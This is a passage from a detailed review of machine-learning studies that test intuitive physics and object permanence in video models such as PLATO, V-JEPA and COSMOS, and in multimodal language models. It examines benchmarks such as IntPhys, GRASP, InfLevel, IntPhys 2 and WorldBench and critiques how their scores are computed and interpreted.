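PLATO still did well when Piloto and colleagues trained its predictor on only 50,000 videos, or about 28 hours. Its average score across the five concepts was 75%. A 3-month-old has had far more experience than that, and Piloto and colleagues present the result as evidence that watching could be enough to learn some basic physics if the learner already represents separate objects.

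The 28-hour figure leaves out part of PLATO's training. The network that produced the object codes had already trained on frames from all 300,000 videos, about 167 hours in total. Those videos also came with perfect outlines of the objects, and a physical event took place every couple of seconds. The result shows that PLATO needs little video to learn how objects move once it has good object codes, but it is not an estimate of how much experience an infant would need.

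Piloto and colleagues also tested PLATO on three of ADEPT's scenarios without retraining it. PLATO got 97% on the long rotation, 79% on the short one and 77% on the wall. These videos contain new shapes, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a screen that rotates up as well as down, so PLATO had learned more than the look of its training videos. The wall result is more informative about the value of object codes than the rotation results, because the networks tested by Smith and colleagues were at chance on the wall, while a network without objects had done well on both rotations. PLATO's scores are not directly comparable with ADEPT's, because Piloto and colleagues cropped the videos and reduced each to 15 frames.

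### What the outlines and tracking supply

When a ball goes behind a pillar and a ball comes out, an infant has to decide whether it is the same ball. PLATO doesn't have to, because the dataset supplies correct outlines and always assigns the same object to the same place in PLATO's list, even after the object has been out of sight. PLATO also keeps a complete record of earlier codes, which preserves information about an object that has disappeared.

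Traub and colleagues conclude that PLATO "side-stepped" the challenge of learning object permanence. They are partly right, because PLATO did not have to learn how to recognise an object when it returns, which is part of treating it as the same lasting thing. But PLATO still had to learn from the training videos that a hidden ball will come out, and when and where it will do so. When Piloto and colleagues left the predictor untrained, PLATO showed no surprise effect, so the outlines and tracking alone do not explain its success.

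The outlines and tracking could still explain much of PLATO's advantage over the flat networks, which received neither. *Can a computer think like a baby?* (2022), a commentary in the same journal, contrasts PLATO with systems that learn "from scratch". PLATO differed from such systems in two ways, because it stored information object by object and also had more correct information to store. Piloto and colleagues point out that the IntPhys networks failed even though they trained with object outlines. This suggests that outlines are not enough, but those networks had no tracking, so the comparison does not separate the two differences either. A better control would give a flat network the same outlines and tracking in a form it could use.

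An earlier experiment from the same group also shows that object codes are not always necessary. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network with a memory but no object codes on videos much like the test events. When they trained a separate network for each of five concepts, all five had higher average surprise scores on the impossible videos. A single network trained on all five concepts did so for four of them. When a plank fell flat through a cube, the network's predicted picture showed the plank resting on the cube.

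PLATO's training videos were much less like its test events. Piloto and colleagues report that in informal trials with more similar videos, the gap between PLATO and the flat networks was considerably smaller. They suggest that object codes help a model apply what it has learned to new events by keeping it from relying too closely on the details of its training videos. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a model with separate objects needs less similarity between its training videos and the events it must predict, but not the stronger claim that physics can be understood only through objects.

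Later models learn for themselves more of what PLATO was given. Traub and colleagues trained Loci-Looped on ADEPT's videos without object outlines. It learns when to update its record of an object from the picture and when to rely on its own prediction. It tracked 96.6% of the objects it had picked out before they went behind a screen, and among the objects it tracked well, its error rose when one failed to reappear. But it needs a picture of the empty background, and Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) note in *iSEE* that the released program makes this picture from the correct object outlines.

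Their own model, iSEE, uses no labels at any stage. When an object goes out of sight, iSEE stops updating its record of the object's appearance but keeps updating its estimate of the object's position. It learns to estimate hidden positions only from where objects reappear, which is similar to how Meltzoff and Moore think infants learn. In animated scenes with a fixed camera, iSEE matched a returning object to its earlier record after 86% of occlusions, compared with 32% for the model it builds on. It located hidden objects nearly as well as a tracker trained with labels (80.9 against 85.0 on a 100-point scale), but did much worse when the camera moved. Paudel and colleagues measured tracking, not surprise, so iSEE has not been given the test that PLATO passed. Their results do show that a model can learn to track hidden objects without the outlines and identities that PLATO needed.

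### X-VoE and hidden causes

ADEPT and PLATO mostly have to detect that an outcome does not fit what came before. Infants sometimes seem to go further and think of a hidden object that would explain an odd event, such as the second rabbit they had seen in hint trials. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test whether models can do this.

In one scenario, a ball rolls behind a wall and either comes out on the far side or bounces back. The benchmark presents this in three settings:

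| Setting | What the video reveals | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What is behind the wall before the ball arrives | 100% |
| Hypothetical | Nothing behind the wall, before or after | 50% |
| Explicative | What is behind the wall, but only at the end | 100% |

In the hypothetical setting, either outcome is possible because there may or may not be a cube behind the wall for the ball to hit. A good model should therefore not consistently assign more surprise to one outcome. In the explicative setting, the wall lifts at the end. If the ball bounced back and there is no cube, the event was impossible, although it seemed possible before the wall lifted. The other scenarios involve two colliding balls, cubes that fall behind a wall, and a ball that does not appear in a low window, as in the experiments by Aguiar and Baillargeon.

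Dai and colleagues built XPL (eXplanation-based Physics Learner) by adding a part to PLATO that fills in the likely states of hidden objects, using earlier and later frames. XPL still uses object outlines and also receives the distance to each point in the scene. Its training videos show only possible events and always reveal what is behind the wall at the beginning and end.

Even a simple video prediction model did well in the predictive setting. In the explicative setting, only XPL was consistently above 50%. Dai and colleagues could also remove the wall from XPL's predicted pictures and see what the model had filled in behind it, such as a cube that would explain why the ball bounced back. This is more direct evidence that XPL inferred a hidden cause than a surprise score alone.

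The scores in the hypothetical setting are harder to interpret, because an ideal model gets 50% but so does one that guesses. Dai and colleagues therefore treat a large gap between the explicative and hypothetical scores as a sign that a model can explain events, and they report a gap of nearly 90 points for XPL in the collision scenario. But an ideal model's gap would be only 50 points. XPL's larger gap means that it scored about 10% or less in the hypothetical setting, so it almost always found the same one of two possible outcomes more surprising. XPL could use the final view to judge what had happened, but before that view it did not treat both explanations as equally plausible. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that XPL struggles in this setting. They also note that their measure counts any difference in surprise, however small, so a slight but consistent preference can push a score far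 from 50%.

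## V-JEPA, a video model trained without object labels

ADEPT and PLATO start with some information about objects. V-JEPA starts without a list of objects, their outlines or a physics engine. It learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that its prediction errors identified the impossible video in nearly every pair from IntPhys. They concluded that a machine can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Later tests have made it less clear what these prediction errors measure.

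### How V-JEPA learns

The name stands for Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. V-JEPA has two main parts, an encoder that turns video into internal representations and a predictor that fills in the missing ones. Each representation is a list of numbers describing a small patch of the video. One step of training works like this:

1. The program takes a clip of 16 frames covering 3 seconds and divides it into patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.
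2. It masks several overlapping rectangles, which hide most of the picture for the whole clip.
3. The encoder turns the visible patches into representations.
4. From these, the predictor estimates the representations of the masked patches.
5. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the representations that the predictor should have produced. The encoder and predictor then change slightly to reduce the error.

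The second encoder is a slowly updated copy of the first. If both encoders could change freely, they could remove all error by giving every patch the same representation, which would be useless.

A model that predicts pixels must try to get every detail right, even unpredictable ones such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. V-JEPA can reduce its error by leaving such details out of its representations. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the representations still capture objects and how they move, because these are predictable.

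The main V-JEPA model learned from three collections of videos. The largest, HowTo100M, contains about 15 years of tutorials on tasks such as cooking. The other two show human activities, such as kayaking, and short actions, such as throwing or uncovering something. None of the test videos appeared in training.

### From prediction error to surprise

To test V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues give it the first few frames of a short window and let it predict the representations of the rest. If the model receives C frames and predicts the next M, its surprise at that point is:

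surprise = average absolute difference between the predicted and actual representations of the M frames

The window then moves forward by two frames and the model predicts again. The video's surprise score is the average surprise over all windows. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher score. To judge a single video, the researchers instead use the highest surprise in any window, because a complicated scene can raise the average.

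On the IntPhys development set, impossible videos produced only about 1.3% to 1.5% more average surprise than possible ones, though the difference was very consistent. With a margin this small, a minor influence unrelated to physics could reverse the result. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises this concern about several V-JEPA models on a harder test. The models' surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way during possible and impossible videos, even in a pair that all of them classified correctly.

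### Scores on three benchmarks

Besides IntPhys and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues used GRASP, a 2023 benchmark of simulated videos designed for multimodal language models. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) describes GRASP's physics part as 16 kinds of scene, each with 128 possible and 128 impossible videos. The scenes cover object permanence, continuity, solidity, and other principles such as gravity and inertia.

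V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys (95% confidence interval 95% to 99%), 66% on GRASP (64% to 68%) and 62% on the filmed videos in InfLevel (60% to 63%). It was the only model that did significantly better than untrained networks on all three. This comparison was important because a benchmark can contain clues unrelated to physics. The 20 untrained networks averaged 58% on the GRASP videos about support, for example.

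The two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. They answer in words, so the researchers showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. Gemini gave no choice in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

The pixel-predicting model, VideoMAEv2, also did only slightly better than untrained networks. It fills in masked patches much as V-JEPA does, but it was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting pixels. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that other pixel-predicting models might succeed.

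One soon did, at least on IntPhys. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) tested COSMOS, a much larger video generator that predicts compressed codes and can rebuild the pixels from them. It also retested V-JEPA and introduced DINO-world, which predicts representations from a separately trained image model. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) retested VideoMAEv2.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
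|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, original test | Its own representations | 98% | 66% | 62% |
| V-JEPA of the same size, retested by Baldassarre and colleagues | Its own representations | 89.4% | 73.0% | 59.9% |
| DINO-world | An image model's representations | 91.3% | 76.0% | 63.7% |
| COSMOS | Codes for rebuilding pixels | 99.5% | 60.1% | 44.8% |
| VideoMAEv2, retested in *Rethinking JEPA* | Pixels | 59.4% | 61.3% | 54.4% |

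A model can score high on IntPhys without representations like V-JEPA's, as COSMOS does. COSMOS does worse on other tests of the same principles, so success on IntPhys doesn't guarantee success on those. Baldassarre and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the original V-JEPA study, treat all three benchmarks as "a sanity check rather than a benchmark".

### Results by principle

To compare principles, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on HowTo100M alone.

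| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
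| GRASP | Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No significant gain | – |
| InfLevel | Object permanence (AI2 calls it continuity) | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| InfLevel | Gravity, solidity | No significant gain | – |

V-JEPA's results are most consistent for object permanence, with clear gains on simulated and filmed videos. Its clearest failure is on solidity. A model with these results might predict that a hidden box will reappear but give no higher surprise score when a screen rotates through the box.

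V-JEPA fails on InfLevel partly because the gravity and solidity trials require memory of an earlier view of the cup or cover. Garrido and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by relabelling the videos as if every cup had a bottom and every cover an intact back. V-JEPA's scores rose significantly, but so did those of the untrained networks. Under the new labels, the impossible gravity videos are those in which an object falls out of the cup and bounces on the table, which is harder to predict than an object staying in the cup. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that V-JEPA predicts that a cup will hold things.

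V-JEPA also failed the solidity and collision tests in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model processes too few frames per second to follow precise contact between objects, or that such contact is rare in its training videos. They also consider whether a learner has to handle objects to understand how they interact, as Piaget thought infants do. They do not attribute these failures to the model's memory of an earlier view.

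### Occluded events and the comparison with adults

Garrido and colleagues also submitted V-JEPA to the full IntPhys test, a valuable check because they could not see the answers. When videos were compared in matched pairs, the main model made errors on less than 1% of changes that happened behind a screen.

The adults in the IntPhys study rated single videos, so the table gives V-JEPA's error rates on single videos too, with 50% as chance.

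| Principle | Where the change happens | V-JEPA | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | In view | 8.0% | 18% |
| Object permanence | Behind a screen | 28.1% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | In view | 11.9% | 22% |
| Shape constancy | Behind a screen | 29.7% | 30% |
| Continuity | In view | 7.8% | 28% |
| Continuity | Behind a screen | 43.9% | 47% |

V-JEPA matched or beat the adults in every row, and both did worse when a screen hid the change. But the adults' ratings are a weak standard, and similar error rates may have different causes, such as inattention in the adults and differences in difficulty between scenes for V-JEPA. The smaller V-JEPA model had error rates of 48% to 49%, near chance, on hidden changes in single videos, but it rarely failed on matched pairs.

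V-JEPA's near-perfect result on pairs is much stronger evidence that a model predicts something about hidden objects than the results of the 2018 networks, which were at chance when a screen hid the objects. But it applies only to short occlusions. On IntPhys, each window covered about 2 seconds, so the model could not connect events before and after a longer occlusion. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a scene with a longer occlusion in which V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when a ball failed to reappear than when it came back.

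### Less video and a smaller model

Garrido and colleagues varied V-JEPA's training data and size. When trained on only 128 hours of HowTo100M, 0.1% of the collection, the model scored over 70% on every IntPhys principle. A version with 115 million adjustable parameters, small by current standards, scored over 85%.

The 128 hours count each video once. The researchers kept total training constant at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model trained on the same footage roughly 2,000 times. The result shows that V-JEPA does not need a great variety of scenes, but it does not show that the model can learn from a week of experience.

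The type of training video mattered more than the masking method. A model trained only on the short clips of people handling things scored close to chance, although those clips focus on motion. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the average IntPhys score by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 on tests of recognising actions. Also hiding the end of each clip, so that the model practised predicting the future, slightly reduced its score.

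### The claim about core knowledge

Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics can come from a general learning principle and "does not require hardwired *core knowledge*" of the kind nativists attribute to infants.

V-JEPA's designers specified neither objects nor physical laws, and the model learned without labels by filling in patches of video. Untrained networks with the same structure scored near chance on IntPhys, so the structure alone does not explain the trained model's success. Changing the masking had only a modest effect, which suggests that success did not depend on a task tailored to physics.

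Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, found further evidence that a newer version, V-JEPA 2, does not contain something like ADEPT's physics engine. They trained simple classifiers to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos using the numbers at each layer of the encoder. Accuracy jumped from near chance to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the encoder. Objects' direction of motion became readable at the same depth, but the encoder represented it almost independently of whether the event was possible, whereas a physics engine would use direction to work out both where an object goes and whether its path is possible.

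The conclusion is best supported for object permanence, continuity and shape constancy, where V-JEPA did well on IntPhys. It does not extend to solidity, which is central to most accounts of core knowledge, because V-JEPA showed no significant gain there. The general learning principle also failed on some kinds of natural video. V-JEPA's successes show that a machine can manage without core knowledge, but they don't establish whether infants do.

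### Choosing how much preceding video to show

Garrido and colleagues tried five values of C, the number of frames the model received before predicting, and reported the best result for each principle on GRASP and InfLevel. Choosing C this way requires knowing which principle is being tested, which, as they point out, infants are not told. Picking the best of several scores also tends to inflate the result. They chose C the same way for the other models, including the untrained networks, which makes the comparisons fairer, but V-JEPA's scores are still too high as estimates of what it would achieve with C fixed in advance.

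A common remedy is to choose the setting using some of the videos and test on the rest. The researchers thought this would not help because scenes that test the same principle are too similar. They also report that giving V-JEPA two frames throughout lowered its scores only slightly. Scores on GRASP varied most with the setting, even for untrained networks.

This criticism applies less to the 98% score on IntPhys. For that test, the researchers took the lowest surprise over all values of C at each starting frame, so they didn't have to choose a value for each principle. This also filtered out high errors when an object entered the scene. The results on the private test also make it unlikely that they had merely tuned the model to the development set.

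V-JEPA usually performed best with only a few frames of context. With two frames, it has no information about an object that disappeared earlier. It can still pass a test of object permanence if the object is visible in those frames and the model predicts that it will be visible again after the occlusion. This prediction is an expectation about a hidden object, but it does not require memory of the object after it has gone out of sight.

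### Flipped and reversed videos

In May 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA's surprise reflects physics or only abrupt motion by transforming videos from GRASP and IntPhys in three ways. They flipped some left to right, flipped others upside down and played others backwards. None of these changes makes motion more abrupt, but they affect the physics differently:

| Transformation | Is the event still physically plausible? | Expected surprise if V-JEPA understands the physics | GRASP result | IntPhys result |
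|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right flip | Yes | No increase | No increase | Increase |
| Upside-down flip | No, if gravity matters | Increase | Increase | No increase |
| Reversal | No, if gravity or momentum matters | Increase | Increase | No increase |

Mirroring a video of a ball rolling off a table leaves the physics intact, since the ball could equally roll off the other side. Turning the video upside down makes the ball fall towards the ceiling, and playing it backwards makes the ball leap from the floor onto the table. The GRASP results were what an understanding of gravity and inertia would predict. The IntPhys results were the opposite, with higher surprise for the mirrored videos.

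The left–right result is the most damaging. Garrido and colleagues randomly mirrored clips during training, as V-JEPA's developers had originally done, so mirrored scenes should not have been unusual for the model. The simplest alternative explanation, that the model responded only to abrupt motion, does not fit either, because such a model should have shown no increase for any of the three transformations. Something else must have influenced the score, and Hu and colleagues have not identified it.

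The missing increases on IntPhys are less informative because many of its scenes contain objects that stay still while a screen rises and falls, and these scenes look just as plausible backwards. In an upside-down video, a motionless object has no visible support, but a model that predicts it will stay still will be right. Hu and colleagues would need to look separately at videos in which gravity or momentum affects the motion.

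The GRASP results don't prove an understanding of physics either. Ordinary videos are rarely upside down, so the flipped ones may have been unfamiliar, and backward motion could be unfamiliar too. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using V-JEPA's representations could tell with 81% accuracy whether a video was playing forwards or backwards, compared with 65% for an image model. The encoder therefore retains information about the direction of time, but it could have learned this from videos of people walking or liquid pouring, without learning about inertia.

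Hu and colleagues presented this work as a conference poster, and their abstract gives no scores or error margins. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no full paper or published reply. The result is a good reason to test V-JEPA's scores further, but it does not invalidate the matched-pair results, because flipping a whole video does not test object permanence.

### Newer versions of V-JEPA

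Newer versions have not resolved these doubts. *Rethinking JEPA* trained three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on 3.6 million videos and scored them as Garrido and colleagues had scored their models. The middle size did best on IntPhys, with 96.9%, but got only 53.0% on GRASP. The largest got 88.5% on IntPhys and 65.1% on GRASP. None exceeded 60.0% on InfLevel.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-JEPA*, tested V-JEPA 2.1 on GRASP, always giving it two frames before each prediction. Its average over eight principles was 50.7%, but this average conceals extreme results:

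| Principle | V-JEPA 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Support | 100% |
| Solidity | 82.4% |
| Object permanence | 56.5% |
| Continuity | 55.1% |
| Gravity | 42.5% |
| Inertia | 36.3% |
| Colour constancy | 32.4% |
| Collision | 0% |

On collisions, V-JEPA 2.1 had a higher surprise score for the possible video in all 128 pairs, so something about those videos made them harder to predict. This is possibly because the struck object starts to move in a normal collision but stays still in the impossible version. If so, the 100% on support may also reflect how hard the motion is to predict rather than what the model has learned about support. When Li and colleagues trained the model further on videos paired with measurements such as speed and joint angles, its average rose to 57.8%, though training on the videos alone raised it to 55.6%.

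The clearest test of this explanation shows the same motion in two settings, one where it is possible and one where it is not. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made simulated videos of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall only with the opening.

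V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the opening and over the platform. The two videos in each pair were identical up to the point where the model made its prediction, so the prediction was the same for both endings. On average, that prediction was closer to a falling ball, even with a solid platform underneath. A researcher who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall. When Hristov and colleagues used a single cutoff to label videos as impossible, the label was right 81% of the time over the opening and 27% of the time over the platform.

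This experiment concerns solidity and support, not hidden objects, and the matched sets in IntPhys already pair each ending with both beginnings, so it does not explain away V-JEPA's success on IntPhys. GRASP matches its videos less closely, so its scores for individual principles need this kind of control before anyone can treat them as measures of what the model expects.

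## IntPhys 2 and models that answer in words or generate video

By early 2025, IntPhys was no longer useful for comparing the best video models, because V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in nearly every pair. Adults had done badly on it, which Meta's researchers attribute partly to the artificial-looking walls that hid the objects. In June 2025, a team at Meta that included Emmanuel Dupoux, one of the makers of IntPhys, published a replacement, IntPhys 2, that was far harder for the models of the time and far easier for people.

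Many newer models can also describe a video in words or generate one. Researchers can therefore ask a model whether an event is possible, or have it continue a scene in which an object has gone out of sight.

### What IntPhys 2 changes

IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of about 10 seconds each, all involving occlusion. They test permanence, continuity, immutability (objects keep their shape and appearance) and solidity. The original IntPhys did not test solidity. Like the original, IntPhys 2 groups its videos in matched sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the two possible videos, it rolls straight on when the path is clear and changes course when bricks block the way. In the two impossible videos, these outcomes are swapped.

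The scenes look realistic, with moving shadows and settings such as a car park or a restaurant. In many of them, the camera causes the occlusion by turning away from a box and back, or by passing behind a wall. When the camera stays still, a rotating cup, a rising sheet or a hot-air balloon hides the object.

A moving camera resembles everyday life, but it makes the test less like the infant experiments, in which the infant sat in front of a fixed stage. A model might fail these videos because it loses track of the changing viewpoint, which the infants did not have to follow.

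The benchmark has three parts:

- **Debug set (60 videos):** simple scenes for adjusting a model. Each video appears in three versions that differ only in details such as the clouds, so a model's answer should not change.
- **Main set (1,012 videos):** scenes that range from coloured balls and cubes on a tiled floor to realistic objects against busy backgrounds.
- **Held-out set (344 videos):** difficult scenes filmed with a moving camera. Meta does not publish the answers, which makes it harder to train a model on them.

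### The scores from 2025

*IntPhys 2* reports these percentages of correct answers, with 50% as chance:

| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.3% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
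| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 52.3% | 49.1% | – |
| COSMOS (4 billion parameters) | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |

The models' main-set scores are too high because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The adult score, by contrast, is based on a majority vote among three people for each video. Each model had only one run on the held-out set.

Picking the best run matters when scores are this close to chance. The models that compute a surprise score had to find the impossible video in each of 506 pairs. A model that guessed would get about 53.6% in the best of 12 independent runs, so the 53.8% for V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 could be luck. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is harder to explain by luck. Its held-out score of 97 out of 172 pairs is less convincing, because a guessing model would do at least as well about one time in 18.

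The gap between V-JEPA 2 and the adults is also wider than it appears in the table, because V-JEPA 2 compared two videos, while the adults had the harder task of judging one at a time. However, each adult eventually saw all four videos of a scene, which may have helped them notice what differed.

Short memory probably explains part of the drop from the original benchmark. V-JEPA did best with windows of less than 3 seconds, which are too short for most of these occlusions. But a longer window may not be enough. In the debug scene where a missing ball did not raise V-JEPA's surprise, the window was long enough to include the ball before it disappeared. Realistic scenery is a less likely cause, because none of the surprise-based models scored above 54% even on the plain, brightly coloured scenes, although there were only about 50 pairs of those.

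A score near chance can also result from how researchers calculate surprise. On the same videos from the original IntPhys, the same COSMOS model scored about 85% when researchers compared its predicted codes with the real ones, but performed at chance when they compared pixels.

### Asking a model whether an event is possible

A multimodal language model answers in words, so researchers can show it one video and ask whether the event is plausible. This task resembles the adults' task more than the infants', and it introduces difficulties that don't arise with a surprise score.

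*IntPhys 2* tested three wordings of the question: a short one, a detailed one that required "yes" or "no", and the same detailed one with 1 or 0 as the answer. The best wording differed from model to model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with "yes" or "no" than with digits, and Qwen-VL 2.5 could not follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Some models gave different answers to the same question about the same video, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

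The frames a model receives may also not show the whole event. Gemini's software took one frame per second, or about 10 from a 10-second video, and a ball can cross a gap in the time between two frames. The researchers stretched the videos to give the models up to 120 frames and told them to ignore the playback speed. Most models did worse with more frames, so missing frames alone do not explain the low scores.

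A yes-or-no answer also hides differences of degree, since a model might rate the impossible video slightly less plausible than its match and still answer "yes" to both. Comparing surprise scores within a pair would reveal that difference. Researchers with access to a language model's output probabilities could similarly compare the probability of "no" for each video.

Language models learn a great deal about physics from text. A model can state that objects persist when hidden and still fail to apply this when judging a video. It may also treat any video as obeying the laws of physics and answer "yes" largely regardless of what the video shows.

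### What a model sees and what it assumes

In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of that assumption in two small open models. They tested the models on IntPhys 2 and reported the results for possible and impossible videos separately. They then used 660 pairs of other videos to train both models to describe what they saw before judging it.

| Model | Correct on possible videos | Correct on impossible videos | Overall |
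|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93.5% | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B after training | 45.5% | 56.7% | 51.1% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 80.2% | 17.8% | 49.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B after training | 54.7% | 49.8% | 52.3% |

A model that always answers "possible" gets every possible video right and every impossible one wrong, so it scores 50%. InternVL2.5-8B came close to doing this. Training greatly reduced the bias, as Zhao and colleagues emphasise, but random guessing would also produce balanced answers, and the trained models remained almost unable to tell the two kinds of video apart.

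Their own benchmark, PriorPair, pairs an ordinary video with an unexpected one. Some of the unexpected videos show impossible events, while others show merely unusual ones, such as a ball rolling past a row of dominoes without touching them, leaving them standing. A model gets credit only if it judges both videos in a pair correctly, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.7% and GPT-4o scored 31.0%. The category closest to object permanence, in which things appear or vanish without a cause, had only nine test pairs, and neither model got any of them right.

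Zhao and colleagues conclude that expectations override visual evidence in these models. In a pilot test that supports this conclusion, VideoLLaMA3 identified the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. There is much less evidence that a model correctly describes an impossible event and then calls it plausible. InternVL2.5-8B described the decisive detail in only 9 of 127 impossible videos, and it called the event plausible in 6 of those 9. Most of its errors therefore began with a description that left out the detail. The model may have failed to perceive the detail, or its expectations may have affected what it reported.

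Taking the pictures away measures a model's assumptions more directly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, a study of conservation, Piaget's term for understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. In one task, someone pours liquid into a glass of a different shape, and the model must say whether the amount is still the same. In a matched control, the amount does change.

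The researchers tested 112 models, and 82 of them got both tasks right in fewer than 10% of matched pairs. Guessing randomly among the three possible answers would get both right in about 11% of pairs. When the researchers gave 62 of the models blank white images, the models still answered that the amount was the same 72% to 86% of the time, depending on which answer had been correct for the original video. Providing more frames did not reliably help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made answers about number and length worse.

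These tasks involve no hidden objects, so they do not measure object permanence. But the blank-image control would be just as useful in a test that does hide objects. If a model answers that a ball should reappear even when given only a blank image, its answer is not evidence that it kept track of a ball.

### Language models in late 2026

The IntPhys 2 scores above are for models from 2025 and earlier, and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 more recent models in October 2026. Its 522 questions ask what people can readily infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two others. Models answer in their own words, and another language model checks each answer against a list of required points.

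| | All questions | Physical and spatial questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% | 26.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's 53.6% is a much better result than the same score on IntPhys 2 would be, because these questions are open-ended and harder to answer by guessing. Its score fell to 6.6% when Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, so its answers depended on them. Newer models also did considerably better than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 14 points higher than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.5%.

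The gap between models and people is real, but the way the questions were selected probably widens it. Reviewers kept only the 522 of 3,466 questions on which they all agreed, which favours questions that people find easy. The researchers classified 8,573 wrong answers and attributed 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to a wrong inference about something not shown, and 5% to faulty logic.

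Only one of the benchmark's 11 categories concerns hidden things, and none of the questions compares matched possible and impossible events. The results suggest that the best models of October 2026 still often misread everyday scenes, but they don't show how well those models would do on IntPhys 2.

### Generators that continue a scene

Researchers can also test a video generator by giving it the beginning of a scene and having it produce the rest, including the return of any hidden object. The test includes no impossible ending for the model to detect, so the task is more like searching for a toy than looking at an outcome. A generator could fail it even if the same model's prediction error would rise when an object failed to return.

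*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) presents such a test. Five of its simulated scenarios, with 25 videos each, concern object permanence. A tracking program outlines the objects in the generated video, and the researchers compare these outlines with the correct ones frame by frame. The score is the area where the two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows results for two versions of COSMOS.

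| What the object does | COSMOS 1, first 33 frames | COSMOS 1, 121 frames | COSMOS 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes behind several thin columns | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Rolls back and forth behind a block | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Bounces behind a raised block | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Passes behind a wall | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bounces behind a larger ball | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Scores were highest for the thin columns, which hide the object only briefly at a time, and much lower for the wall. On filmed scenes of object permanence, the COSMOS models scored between 0.31 and 0.37.

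These numbers measure how closely a generated video matches the correct one, which is a stricter requirement than object permanence. If a square object is half its width away from the correct position, the overlap score is one third. If the object comes out from behind the wall slightly late, it may score zero in many frames even though the model has preserved it.

Timing errors are likely, because Upadhyay and colleagues found that generated objects often followed believable paths at the wrong speed. In COSMOS 2.5's continuations of filmed falls, objects accelerated at an average of 4.8 metres per second squared instead of 9.8. The overlap scores correlated well with people's ratings of motion quality (0.85), but this correlation does not distinguish objects that vanished from objects that were late. WorldBench therefore shows that these generators predict hidden motion inaccurately, but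 it does not show that they lack object permanence.

### Training a generator on hidden objects

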